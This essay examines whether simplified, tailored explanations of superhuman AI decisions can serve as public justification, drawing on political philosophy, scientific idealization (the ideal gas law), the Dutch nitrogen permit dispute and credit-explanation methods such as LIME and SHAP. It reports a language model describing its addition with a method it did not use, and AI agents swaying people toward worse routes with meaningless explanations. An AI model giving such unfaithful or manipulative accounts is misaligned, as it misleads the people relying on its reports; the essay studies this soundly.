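# Simplified, Tailored Explanations of Superhuman Reasoning as Public Justification

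## Public justification and simplified explanation

A decision is publicly justified when everyone bound by it has good enough reason, from their own standpoint, to accept it. Political philosophers use the idea mainly to test laws and constitutions. Computer systems now contribute to decisions of comparable importance. Governments use them to allocate welfare and inform decisions about pretrial detention, and companies use them to price insurance and moderate online posts.

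Suppose one such system decides better than the best human experts, but nobody can fully follow its reasoning, because it is too long to read through or relies on concepts people do not have. Such reasoning is called superhuman. The agency that runs the system instead gives each citizen a short account of the decision, tailored to what that citizen knows. A citizen may find the account clear and convincing even if it does not justify the decision. Whether it justifies the decision depends in part on how the account relates to the reasoning it replaces.

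Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, attributes the opacity of such systems to secrecy, the large number of interacting parts, and the mathematics of machine learning, which finds patterns across billions of relations between variables. A company could end the secrecy by publishing what it knows, but the other two sources of opacity would remain.

A good track record does not obviously remove the need for reasons. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund: even if the Pope had a direct line to God's will, it would not follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, similarly treats a machine's opacity as a defect of legitimacy, whatever its measured accuracy. Other philosophers hold that competence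 is enough, and that wise use of power answers any complaint about who holds it. Lazar rejects that view, arguing that the right to govern has to come from the people governed.

### What public justification requires

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, a coercive law is publicly justified if and only if every member of the public it binds has a sufficient reason of their own to endorse it. A reason is sufficient when some considerations favour it and none defeat it. A reason that is sufficient for most citizens therefore does not justify the law to the rest.

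In John Rawls's account of public justification, people exercise power properly only when they sincerely believe that other citizens may reasonably accept the reasons they offer. Gerald Gaus focused on the reasons themselves, holding that a person's reason justifies if it would stay stable under sustained criticism and new information. When an official gives a citizen a short account of a machine's decision, Rawls's test is whether the official sincerely believed the citizen may reasonably accept it, and Gaus's is whether the citizen would still accept it after learning more.

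In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls wrote that some people will reject public reason because they want fundamental questions settled by the best reasons according to their own idea of the whole truth. Someone who wants a superhuman system's answer accepted simply because it is the best answer holds a similar position.

The public justification principle does not require anyone to state the reasons for a law, since a law can rest on reasons that every citizen has but nobody has ever stated. Lazar arrives at a duty to explain by adding a condition he calls publicity, which requires that people who authorise others to govern them be able to find out whether those others govern legitimately and with proper authority. He imagines a town that secretly deputises 100 litter constables, chosen at random by a computer that keeps no record. The next day none of the constables can prove their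 appointment, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any authority. On his account, the powerful must be able to explain their decisions when called on, but they need not attach an explanation to every decision. Citizens need to understand only enough to judge whether the power is legitimate.

### Intelligible, accessible and shared reasons

Citizens disagree about religion, morality and the weight of evidence, so theorists must decide which reasons count toward public justification. The philosopher Kevin Vallier sorts these reasons by distinguishing a reason from the standards people use to evaluate it.

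A reason is *intelligible* when other people can see that it is justified by the standards of the person who holds it. A citizen might support a law because of philosophical arguments about God's goodness. Her neighbours may think that people cannot learn about the supernatural by reasoning, and still recognise that she has grounds for her view by her own standards.

A reason is *accessible* when it is justified for its holder by standards everyone shares, even if some people reject the reason itself. A specific prediction from a climate model is an example, because people broadly accept the scientific method even though climate scientists dispute the models behind particular predictions.

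A reason is *shared* when common standards justify it for every member of the public, so that each can affirm it as their own. The general claim that human emissions are warming the planet may be a shared reason, since climate scientists agree on it.

Theorists of "convergence", such as Gaus and Vallier, accept intelligible reasons, so different citizens can support the same law on different grounds. The more common "consensus" view requires accessible or shared reasons. In *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, Badano and Bonotti defend accessibility, the middle position between intelligible and shared reasons. They argue that requiring shared reasons would exclude most of science, because well-informed people continue to disagree about it. They also argue that when other citizens see a reason as justified only by its holder's standards, they confirm that the reason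 is private.

Their position has to deal with ignorance, since most people cannot check a climate model. Philosophers usually attribute to citizens the reasons they would have if they were better informed and reasoned more carefully, but disagree about how far to take this. Badano and Bonotti set the limit at what a person of normal capacities could have learned. For example, a lawyer could have studied climate science instead and learned enough to see whether an expert had made a gross mistake, such as ignoring a counterexample or confusing a sufficient condition with a necessary one. Vallier similarly argues that nobody should ascribe to Newton reasons based on Einstein's physics, because Newton had no way to get the necessary information.

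Superhuman reasoning strains this limit. If its steps are too many or too strange for any human, no one could have learned to check them by choosing a different career. A citizen can check the simplified explanation, but it is unclear how much she learns about the decision by doing so.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation is an account of why the system decided as it did, whereas a justification gives reasons why people should accept the decision. Lazar defines explaining as communicating information that lets an audience reach a justified understanding, and he adds that feeling that one understands is not enough. For example, followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory no doubt think they understand American politics, but they are mistaken.

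Binns uses a car insurance case from a European Union court decision to show one way a true explanation can be inadequate. Being a woman may correlate with driving more responsibly without causing it. An insurer could truthfully and completely explain a woman's lower premium by reporting that its model found this correlation and applied it. A customer who thinks that only causes can justify different treatment would fully understand this explanation and still object. Binns concludes that organisations can give reasons and explanations without giving a justification that the people affected will accept.

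Justification may also require less explanation than expected. Binns suggests that for some systems the goal matters more than the mechanism. Users of a search engine may care more about whether it ranks pages by popularity, authenticity or novelty than about how it computes the ranking. Lazar likewise allows that showing that a decision system is legitimate as a whole may work as well as showing that each decision is legitimate, especially when the stakes for any one person are modest.

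A public justification may not explain how a decision was made. An agency can give sound reasons for a decision even if those reasons played no part in making it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced a model's output, from its *plausibility*, how convincing people find it. They add in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

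A language model's explanation of how it did a simple addition can be plausible without being faithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces parts of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, as it adds 36 and 59. The model used parallel paths, one estimating the size of the answer and another working out the last digit, and combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to find its own way of doing it.

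The school method is still an excellent reason to believe that the answer is 95, and any reader can work through it. It justifies the answer even though it is a false report of the computation. The falsehood does the reader little harm here because she can check the sum herself, but she cannot check superhuman reasoning this way.

An explanation can also be faithful but unhelpful to its audience. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark reverse engineered three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers as a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating their helices to produce the helix for the sum, and their experiments gave strong evidence that the helix plays a causal role in addition. This explanation would probably baffle someone who wanted to know why 36 plus 59 equals 95.

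Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge mistakes for the model's real reasoning. The judge can't detect the problem by reading closely. Anyone who understood the model well enough to assess the explanation would not need it, so the judge's opinion of it measures only its plausibility.

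An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since every explanation is an approximation that loses information. They call for grading faithfulness by degree and for ways to tell when a method is faithful enough for a given use.

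### Three ways to simplify

If every explanation loses something, it helps to know how. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) surveys several forms of explanation for language models, which illustrate three ways to simplify: omitting content, distorting it, and translating it into concepts the audience already has.

A *highlight explanation* marks the words in the input that most affected the output, without showing how those words worked together. In Sun's example, a model checks a claim against a piece of evidence, and the highlighted words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". All three may well have mattered, but the list doesn't show that "Rodney" in the claim matched "Rodney" in the evidence, so a reader could know every important word and still miss the reason for the output.

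Distortion replaces a complicated process with a simpler one that behaves differently. *Local surrogate* methods approximate a model's behaviour around a single case with a simple, readable model, such as a weighted sum in which each factor pushes the result steadily up or down. Lazar notes that machine-learning models often have sudden jumps, gaps and reversals of direction instead. The weighted sum may work well near the original case but mislead someone who relies on it further away. Science teachers also distort on purpose, in the strictly false first lessons known as lies-to-children, and scientists do so in what philosophers call idealizations.

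Translation puts the system's reasons into words and concepts the audience already has. *Natural language explanations* do this in ordinary prose, and Sun notes that people find them easier to understand than highlights. Translation can mislead when it replaces an unfamiliar concept with a familiar one that plays a different role in the reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg describe explanation generators that learn from example explanations in text. These generators can produce fluent text that isn't guaranteed to match the model's reasoning. Where people have no equivalent concept, the translator must either teach the new one or settle for the closest familiar one.

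A paragraph written for a citizen usually combines all three. It might mention two factors out of thousands, treat them as if they acted separately, and describe them in everyday words.

### Tailoring and the loss of detail

Tailoring means changing an explanation's content, level or wording to suit its audience. A doctor and a schoolchild might receive the same reason at different levels, or different reasons. Convergence theorists can accept different reasons more readily than consensus theorists, who want people to share at least the standards for evaluating reasons.

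Lazar does not think democracy requires individual tailoring. He argues that citizenship demands some understanding from people, and that nobody is owed an explanation fitted to their particular incapacities. It is enough if a reasonably competent member of the community can tell whether those in power are using it legitimately. Tailoring becomes attractive when a single explanation would be too hard for some readers and not detailed enough for others.

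A more detailed explanation can describe a system more accurately, but it is harder for readers to understand. OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 with a 100-page technical paper and another 60 pages on risks and safeguards. Lazar found valuable detail in both, and also evidence of how complex the whole system was. Examining a model's internal computation does not yet solve this problem. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that people needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

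Simplifying an explanation makes it easier for citizens to follow but risks omitting reasons that matter. Much of what a system computes, perhaps most of it, may be irrelevant to whether its decision was acceptable, and a good summary would leave that out. But a summary might also omit the one consideration that a citizen would have objected to, and a citizen who has only the summary may not be able to tell.

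## The ideal gas law and other simplifications taught to students

Teachers often tell their students things that aren't true. A primary school teacher says that you can't take 3 from 2, confident that someone will introduce negative numbers later. A chemistry teacher draws electrons circling the nucleus like planets, although physicists gave up that picture for quantum mechanics about a century ago. Few people object, even though the student usually can't tell what the teacher has changed or left out.

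The biologist Jack Cohen and the mathematician Ian Stewart call an explanation of this kind a lie-to-children. In *The Collapse of Chaos* (1994), they treated such explanations as myths that pass on a culture's knowledge in a form that is good enough but not completely true. In *Figments of Reality* (1997), they argued that any description a human mind can grasp is a lie-to-children of some sort, because the truth is too complicated for us.

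The phrase reached a wider audience through *The Science of Discworld* (1999), which they wrote with the novelist Terry Pratchett. They expected some readers to dispute the word "lie" but kept it because a lie told for the best possible reasons is still a lie. Pratchett warned in an interview that the metaphors people use to learn science "bite us in the bum if we think they're the same as the truth".

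### When a lie-to-children is acceptable

Good intentions are not enough to justify a simplification. Parents who tell a child that a stork brought the baby also mean well, but the child can't build on the story and later has to discard all of it. By contrast, a student who learns the planetary model of the atom finds out how many electrons sit in each shell. This helps her work out how atoms bond, and she can keep the shells when quantum mechanics replaces the orbits.

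The geophysicist Kim Kastens and her daughter Dana Chayes proposed that a teacher who tells students a simplifying lie should understand the truth beyond it and have a plan for leading them to that truth. Otherwise students may have to unlearn the lie, which makes the next teacher's job harder.

A teacher can also warn students that an explanation is simplified. In a 1986 programming lecture, Gerald Sussman told his students that the real machine might not carry out a procedure the way he was about to describe. He compared his model to the formula V = IR for an electrical resistor, which works until so much current flows through the resistor that it "goes boom". He said the model would do for the next few days, and then they would move on to more detailed ones.

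These examples suggest that a lie-to-children is acceptable when the student gains something they keep after the lie is corrected, and when someone who knows better can correct it.

### Why false models give understanding

Scientists also use false models among themselves, even when they know the fuller theory. Elgin (2022) defends this practice in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*. She calls a model a felicitous falsehood when its inaccuracy helps people see something that an accurate description would hide.

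One of Elgin's examples is a dripping tap. Near the point where a drop breaks off, physicists treat the water as a vertical line and ignore gravity. Both assumptions are false, but they are idealizations, deliberate distortions that bring out what matters. They make the equations solvable and show why different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point. Elgin argues that someone who could calculate every detail of every drip would still miss this, because the details differ from case to case and would hide the common pattern.

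The philosopher Michael Strevens proposes that a model may distort only factors that are not difference-makers. A difference-maker is a factor whose change would have changed the outcome. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes the test as removing or distorting a factor and seeing whether the outcome still follows. For example, a physicist may treat gas molecules as perfect spheres, though they are not, because their exact shape makes no difference to how the pressure of a gas changes with its volume.

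Elgin goes further and argues that scientists should leave out irrelevant factors, because people assume that whatever an expert mentions matters. If a speaker lists fifty factors and adds that forty-seven have no effect, her audience will wonder why she mentioned those forty-seven.

Strevens's rule may be too strict. Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, argues that scientists may distort even difference-makers when they are studying something else. Biologists often assume an infinite population so that they can ignore genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is, even though drift may well have affected the trait under study. Potochnik accepts this assumption if the biologist wants to understand the part natural selection played and drift did not swamp it, but rejects it if the biologist wants to understand drift.

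The disagreement matters to anyone who has to explain a decision. If an official leaves out a factor that changed the outcome, Strevens's rule counts this as a mistake, but Potochnik's view may allow it when she was answering a question about something else. Much then depends on who chooses the question, and citizens who receive a short explanation usually don't choose it.

### The same falsehood at two volumes

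Philosophers return again and again to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of *n* moles of gas, with *R* a constant:

PV = nRT

The law treats molecules as points that take up no room and exert no forces on each other. Neither assumption is true. The Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected for both:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here *b* accounts for the volume of the molecules and *a* for how strongly they attract each other. Typical textbook values for carbon dioxide are *a* = 3.64 L²·bar/mol² and *b* = 0.0427 L/mol.

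For one mole of carbon dioxide (about 44 grams) at 300 K (27 °C), *RT* is 24.94 litre-bars. The ideal pressure is *RT*/*V*, and the van der Waals pressure is *RT*/(*V* − *b*) − *a*/*V*². In half a litre, the ideal law gives 24.94/0.5 = 49.9 bar, while the van der Waals equation gives 54.54 − 14.56 = 39.98 bar.

| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Error of the ideal law |
|---|---|---|---|
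| 24.9 litres | 1.002 bar | 0.998 bar | 0.4% too high |
| 0.5 litres | 49.9 bar | 40.0 bar | 25% too high |

Both rows use the same false assumption, that gas molecules have no size and do not attract each other. In the large container, the molecules are so far apart that this assumption hardly changes the calculated pressure. In the small one, attraction alone lowers the pressure by more than 14 bar, so attraction is a difference-maker for anyone who needs to know the pressure.

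A student who knows only the ideal law can't see this from the formula, which has no term for the size of molecules or the attraction between them. Nothing in it shows that the result of 49.9 bar is less accurate than the result of 1.002 bar. A gas dealer who reads 40 bar on a half-litre cylinder of carbon dioxide and uses the ideal law would calculate that it holds 0.80 moles. It actually holds 1, so she would charge for a fifth less gas than she sells.

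Physicists can check how much a simplification costs by adding the missing detail in stages. For one mole, they write the pressure as a series called the virial equation:

PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

The coefficients *B*, *C* and *D* depend on the temperature and on the forces between molecules. Elgin notes that each added term rests on more detailed assumptions about those forces. Expanding the van der Waals equation in this way for the half-litre container gives 49.9 bar with no corrections, 39.6 with one, 39.9 with two and 40.0 with three, so the first correction makes nearly all of the difference. At 24.9 litres, even that correction changes the pressure by only 0.4%.

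Sullivan points out that a physicist can therefore show, without assuming anything false, that molecular interactions are negligible at low pressure. She still thinks the ideal law will always be useful, because it shows more clearly than the longer equation which factors matter and which don't.

The law is still useful at half a litre, despite its 25% error. Heating the container to 330 K raises the pressure by 5.0 bar according to the ideal law and by 5.5 bar according to the van der Waals equation. Potochnik's example of a sealed container is a can of hairspray in a hot car. The ideal law explains well why the pressure in such a can rises, even though it is too inaccurate for the dealer who needs an exact quantity.

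### The Dutch nitrogen model

Unlike the gas dealer's mistake, which costs her own money, a simplification in a government model can cost other people money. In the Netherlands, nitrogen compounds from traffic, livestock and industry drift onto protected nature reserves, where too much can damage the habitat. Authorities use a program called AERIUS Calculator to work out how much a proposed road or barn would add. For several years the program counted nitrogen from road traffic only up to 5 km from the road, but applied no such limit to livestock barns.

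Sullivan contrasts this model with the ideal gas law. In her account, the modellers introduced the limit to simplify the computation and later dropped it because it overstated how much farms were to blame.

The Dutch government has given a different reason for the limit. In a 2020 written answer in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, the lower house's record of questions to ministers, the infrastructure minister said that two ministries chose the calculation method for roads in 2015, and that beyond a few kilometres nobody could meaningfully trace the extra nitrogen to one project. She accepted that a relatively large share of emissions travels far from the source, but said it spreads so widely that each distant hectare receives a fraction of what a nearby hectare does. The yearly national totals still included all road emissions, calculated with another model.

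The limit therefore had a narrower effect than Sullivan's description suggests. The national totals did not attribute nitrogen from roads to farms. But a farmer who wanted a permit had to account for distant pollution that road planners could ignore.

The Adviescollege Meten en Berekenen Stikstof, an advisory committee, reviewed the system in *Meer meten, robuuster rekenen* (2020) and judged the national calculations fit for their purpose but the permit calculator unfit. One reason was that policy demanded more local detail than the science could support. Another was the unequal treatment of sectors, which the 5 km limit made worse. According to Pig Business' *Commissie-Hordijk*, in the farming press, the committee's chair said that if any sector deserved a limit it was farming, because a larger share of farms' ammonia than of traffic's nitrogen oxides lands close to the source. The committee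 preferred to treat all sectors alike.

The dispute reached the country's highest administrative court through a plan to extend the A15 motorway near Arnhem. Part of the route and some surrounding roads that would carry more traffic lay outside the 5 km limit, so the calculation left out their effect on the reserves, according to the Raad van State's *Minister I&W moet stikstofgevolgen tracébesluit ViA15 beter motiveren* (2021). The court found that the minister had no good explanation for treating traffic differently from livestock or shipping, and gave her six months to justify the decision or change it.

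Officials then set a 25 km limit for every source of nitrogen. Answering questions in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2022), the minister for nature said that this ended the unequal treatment, and denied that the government's handling of the committee's advice had disadvantaged farming or industry relative to road traffic. The court later upheld the new limit, as Agraaf's *Afkapgrens van 25 kilometer voor stikstofneerslag blijft overeind* reported.

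The new limit is a distortion too, since nitrogen can travel hundreds of kilometres, but it applied to everybody, and the court accepted it. If distant nitrogen could not be traced to a single road, it may have been just as hard to trace to a single barn, so the original reason did not explain why only roads got the benefit.

Whether the 5 km limit left out a difference-maker depends on the question. Someone estimating how much nitrogen a road adds to each hectare might reasonably ignore the small amounts that land far away. But the limit matters to anyone asking whether roads and farms face the same rule, because it made their rules unequal. A check on accuracy per hectare could have missed this inequality. People found it because they could learn the rule, compare the two sectors and demand a reason.

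### Students, physicists and citizens

Someone who wants to give citizens short accounts of superhuman reasoning could appeal to the ideal gas law. Nobody thinks a teacher wrongs a student by teaching PV = nRT, so it may seem odd to object when an agency gives a citizen a similar simplification.

But the student has advantages that the citizen may lack. She can go on to learn the van der Waals equation, and physicists can tell her where the ideal law fails. ComPADRE's *Reading the content in the ideal gas law*, a physics teaching page, warns that the law holds only for dilute gases. Sullivan thinks the law succeeds mainly because its users generally know enough physics to see where it idealizes, whereas many people who receive explanations of AI decisions lack comparable background knowledge.

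With superhuman reasoning, there may be no further lesson that a person could take, and no expert who knows where the simplification needs a warning. The decision also binds the citizen whether or not she finds the explanation helpful. If her circumstances are unusual, the simplification may fail for her, as it does for the gas in the half-litre container, and her explanation could still be worded as clearly and confidently as everyone else's.

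The best reply is that most students never go on to the fuller theory either. Many learn the ideal gas law, never hear of van der Waals, and still understand something true about gases. Science may never reach a final theory anyway. Elgin observes that scientists expect better models to replace today's, but do not expect to reach the unvarnished truth. If citizens can accept engineering that rests on physics they stopped studying at sixteen, it is not obvious why they need a complete account of a machine's reasoning.

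People can also find out where a simplification fails without knowing the fuller theory. A chemist who knew nothing about forces between molecules could still measure the pressure of a mole of carbon dioxide in a half-litre cylinder and get about 40 bar instead of the 49.9 the ideal gas law predicts. Similarly, independent testers could compare a short account of a system's reasoning with the system's decisions in many cases and publish the range in which the two agree. Citizens would then get the account with a warning about its limits, and would depend on the testers much as students depend on physicists.

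This reply answers much of the objection, because it replaces the impossible task of following the reasoning with one that people can do. But it works less well for reasons than for gas pressures. A gauge measures the quantity the chemist cares about, whereas a citizen may care about why the system decided as it did, and an account can predict the decisions correctly but get the reason wrong. If two factors went together in every case tested, for example, the account could name the wrong one. The testers might separate the factors by changing only one, but they would first have to suspect that the second factor mattered. That was possible in the Dutch case because the 5 km limit was an ordinary rule that a committee, a court and an environmental group could all understand, but a superhuman system may rely on a factor that nobody has thought to test.

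## Reasons given for refused credit

Lending is a practical test of whether people could check a short account of a system against the system's own decisions. Researchers have built several methods for explaining what a credit model did, and courts and legislators have had to decide what lenders owe the people they turn down. A credit model raises the problem if it is too complicated for the applicant to follow, even if it isn't superhuman.

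Suppose an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and already has large debts asks a bank for a loan. The bank's model scores every application out of 100, and the bank lends to anyone who scores 70 or more. She scores 50. Nobody at the bank can find the reason by reading the model, so the bank uses a post hoc explanation, an account of the decision that a separate method produces afterwards.

### LIME

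One of the best-known local surrogate methods is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It works on any model, because it uses only what goes in and what comes out. For the loan, it would go like this:

1. The program makes thousands of altered copies of the application, with a higher income in one, smaller debts in another, and both in a third.
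2. It runs the bank's model on every copy and records the scores.
3. It gives each copy a weight, so that copies close to the real application count for more.
4. It fits a simple formula to the weighted scores. In this formula each factor has one fixed effect, and the effects add up. A cap on the number of factors keeps the formula short enough to read.
5. It reports the factors that remain, with the size of their effects.

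The weight of a copy at distance *D* from the real application is exp(−*D*²/σ²). An identical copy has a weight of 1, a copy at distance σ has 0.37, and a copy at twice that distance has 0.02. LIME picks the formula with the smallest weighted sum of squared differences from the model's scores. Whoever runs the program chooses σ, and so decides how close a copy must be to carry much weight.

Using LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees, from 5,000 copies, in under three seconds on a laptop. The method can also expose bad reasons that accuracy figures alone would not reveal. They tested it on a program that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen messages right. LIME showed that for one message the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. In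 the training data, 99% of the messages containing "Posting" happened to belong to the atheism group.

The formula could still mislead our applicant. Suppose that at incomes around £30,000, each extra £1,000 adds half a point to her score. She is 20 points short, so the formula implies she needs another £40,000 a year. Suppose also that the bank's model has a sudden jump, so that she would pass at £45,000. A larger σ would include the jump, but then the formula would fit cases close to hers less well.

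The copies are also random, so two runs on the same application can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to this randomness. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### SHAP

A year after LIME appeared, Lundberg and Lee (2017) pointed out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that LIME and five other methods all explain an output as a starting value plus one number for each factor. They proposed that these numbers should add up to the model's actual output, that a missing factor should get zero, and that a factor's number should not go down if the model changes so that the factor contributes more.

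Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of numbers has all of these properties. The numbers come from game theory, where economists use them to divide a team's winnings fairly among the players. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, treats the factors as the players and the score as the winnings.

Suppose the average score is 80 among all the bank's applicants, 70 among those with the same income as our applicant, and 75 among those with the same debts. She scored 50. SHAP accounts for the difference between 80 and 50 by bringing in one factor at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each factor changes the score.

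| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | −10 | −20 |
| Debts first | −25 | −5 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | −17.5 | −12.5 |

The two averages add up to −30, exactly the gap between 80 and 50. For *M* factors the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where φᵢ is the value for factor *i*, *S* runs over every group of factors that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the average score of applicants who match ours on the factors in *S*.

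Unlike LIME, SHAP guarantees that its numbers add up in this way, but they don't show how factors interact. On its own, our applicant's income lowers the expected score by 10 points, and her debts alone lower it by 5. The other 15 points come from having both at once, and SHAP splits them evenly between the two. If the bank tells her that her income lowered her score by 17.5 points, she won't learn that a low income is much less of a problem for someone without debts.

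Exact SHAP values also take a lot of computing. Twenty factors form more than a million groups, so in practice programs estimate the values, often by assuming that the factors are independent. Income and debt usually aren't, so a program that makes this assumption may score people who could hardly exist, such as someone on £12,000 a year with a £900,000 mortgage.

### Counterfactual explanations

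LIME and SHAP estimate how much each factor counted. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling the applicant what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In their example, the lender tells someone with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough. A program finds such a statement by trying changes to the application and looking for the smallest one that reverses the model's decision. The application with that change corresponds to what philosophers call the closest possible world.

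A counterfactual explanation is easy to understand and doesn't require the lender to reveal its model. It can also be strictly true, because the program has tested it by running the model on the altered application. Wachter and colleagues thought it could help a person understand a decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her how to get a better result next time.

However, Wachter and colleagues note that such a statement describes only what the decision-maker believes, which may be false. They give the example of someone who trusts another person for being a Capricorn. If a lender's model scored people by star sign, "you would have got the loan if you had been a Capricorn" would be an accurate explanation.

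There are usually many true counterfactuals. Our applicant might also have passed with smaller debts, or with a slightly higher income and slightly smaller debts. Wachter and colleagues suggest that several varied counterfactuals may help more than the single closest one, and that the choice should take account of what the person can change.

Each statement also assumes that everything else stays the same. If our applicant changes jobs to earn £45,000, she will have been in the new job for only a few weeks, which may count against her in the model. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest working out changes in income and career together.

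### Must these explanations be wrong?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin 2018) argues that nobody should rely on post hoc explanations when the stakes are high. Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong," because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and someone who can't tell which cases it gets wrong can't trust it for any case.

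A bank could partly answer this by running both the model and the explanation on the applicant's own case and checking whether they agree. SHAP values agree with the model's score by design. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how faithful each explanation is and telling the user.

This check would not catch an explanation that gets the decision right but names the wrong factor. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. It uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, but not race itself. An explanation based on race could therefore predict the model's outputs fairly well, and a defendant might be told that the model predicted his arrest because he is black. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a mistake of this kind when it accused COMPAS, a commercial program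 used in US courts, of depending on race. She would rather call such accounts "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

Rudin proposes using models that people can read instead. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but she reports that a model with three simple rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest equally well. She has also worked on financial risk, and had not found a high-stakes application there or elsewhere that needed a model nobody could read.

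If she is right about credit, the bank should replace its model with a short, readable one, and our applicant could then read the actual rule used to refuse her. This option isn't available for superhuman reasoning, because nobody would need the superhuman model if a readable one did just as well.

Sullivan reports an opposing view from the philosopher Will Fleisher (2022), who defends LIME and similar methods as idealizations like the ideal gas law. They simplify, identify the factors that make a difference, and focus on one causal pattern. On this view, the applicant can still learn something true about what drove her score even though LIME's formula works nothing like the bank's model, just as the gas law is still useful even though it ignores the space molecules take up.

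Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is not an objection, but she wants evidence that a particular method follows Strevens's rule for idealizations, which is that they may distort only what makes no difference. She offers three ways to test this.

Her *map* rule requires the explanation to give the same output as the model for every possible input. This rule is the easiest to check, but an explanation based on the wrong factors could satisfy it, as Rudin's example shows.

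Under her *elimination* rule, testers remove the factors that the explanation treats as irrelevant from the model's input, in any combination, and see whether the decision stays the same. Suppose the bank tells our applicant that her income was the reason and doesn't mention her debts. If the testers remove the debts by averaging over applicants with her income, the score rises to 70 and she passes. The explanation fails because it left out a difference-maker. An explanation that mentioned only her debts would also fail, since removing her income in the same way raises the score to 75.

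Her *prob* rule relaxes either of the others, so that it has to hold only with more than some chosen probability.

Sullivan cites a 2019 study by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, in which the best explanation method only approached 85% agreement with the model and LIME often scored lower. These methods therefore fail the *map* rule. They might pass its *prob* version, but Sullivan thinks even 80% may be too low for anyone who wants to know what caused a decision. Most applicants want the actual reason for their refusal, and the most probable reason may not help them. At 85% agreement, the explanation would point to a different outcome from the model's in 1,500 of 10,000 decisions, and it might still give the wrong reason in some of the other 8,500.

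In 2024 Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested *elimination* directly. She cites work showing that people can manipulate LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods, and that small changes in the input can alter an explanation a lot. This suggests that the methods would not reliably pass such a test. She concludes that the leading methods often fail as idealizations. Her conclusion assumes that Strevens's rule is the right standard, and she allows that another might suit these methods better. For example, engineers could compare several imperfect explanations of the same decision, as chemists use incompatible models of the same molecule. She doubts that this would help ordinary users, who may find conflicting explanations confusing.

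*Elimination* also leaves testers with an awkward choice of what to put in place of the factor they remove, and the result depends on that choice. Most models can't run with the debts left blank, so testers have to fill in some value. If they used the debts of the most indebted applicant instead of an average, our applicant would probably still be refused, and the explanation that mentioned only her income would pass.

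### Explanations that win trust

Applicants can't run these tests themselves, and user studies suggest they would miss many failures. Sullivan cites a 2020 study by Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, who found that LIME can manipulate users' trust.

In a later experiment, reported in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people maps with several driving routes, each marked with its journey time, and asked them to choose one. An AI agent then recommended a route, usually a longer one, and gave an essentially meaningless explanation. When the participants chose again, 44 of the 50 changed their minds at least once.

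The style of explanation made a large difference. One agent wrote at length about topography and traffic signals without adding information, and another compared its route only with slower ones. Both persuaded people more than 43% of the time. An agent that talked about formulas succeeded 15% of the time, and one that flattered people 18%. When Masters and colleagues replaced the explanations with a plain table that ranked the routes by speed, a bad recommendation changed people's minds only 10.7% of the time.

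The study was small and little was at stake, and someone who has just been refused a loan is likely to be more suspicious than someone choosing a route. But many participants followed the explanation even though they could see the journey times, the one fact that mattered. A loan applicant usually has no comparable information to check an explanation against.

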